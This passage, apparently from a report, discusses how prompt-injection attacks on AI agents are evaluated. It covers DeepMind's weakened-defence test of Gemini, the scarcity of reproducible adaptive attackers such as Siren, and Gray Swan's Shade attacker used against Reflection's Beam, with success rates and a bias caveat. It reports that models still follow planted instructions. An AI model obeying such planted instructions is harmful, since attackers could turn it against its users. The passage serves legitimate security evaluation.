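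DeepMind made the attacker's job easier in its test by switching off the protections that normally surround Gemini and by giving the attacker harmless goals, such as recording a health measurement while the user was booking a tutor. A model may refuse to leak a password because the request is harmful, even if it would follow a planted instruction that looked innocent. The results therefore show that models still follow planted instructions they should ignore, but not how often an attacker could harm someone who uses Gemini.

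Outside researchers may find it hard to repeat such a test on each new model, because most teams withhold their attackers to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues identify only one adaptive attacker that others can reproduce, Siren, and it rarely succeeds even against the previous generation of models. A team that relied on Siren would probably conclude that current models are much safer than they are.

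A company can instead hire an outside firm that keeps its attacker up to date. For Beam, Reflection hired Gray Swan, whose attacker, Shade, could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual prompt injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios Shade found at least one that did. By comparison, Reflection's fixed attack had success rates of only 3.1% and 3.6% without the protective instruction, although the scenarios and agent software also differed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns against using Shade's results to rank models, because Gray Swan had trained the injection attacker against Claude. Claude models may therefore look weaker than they would against an attacker trained on competing models.
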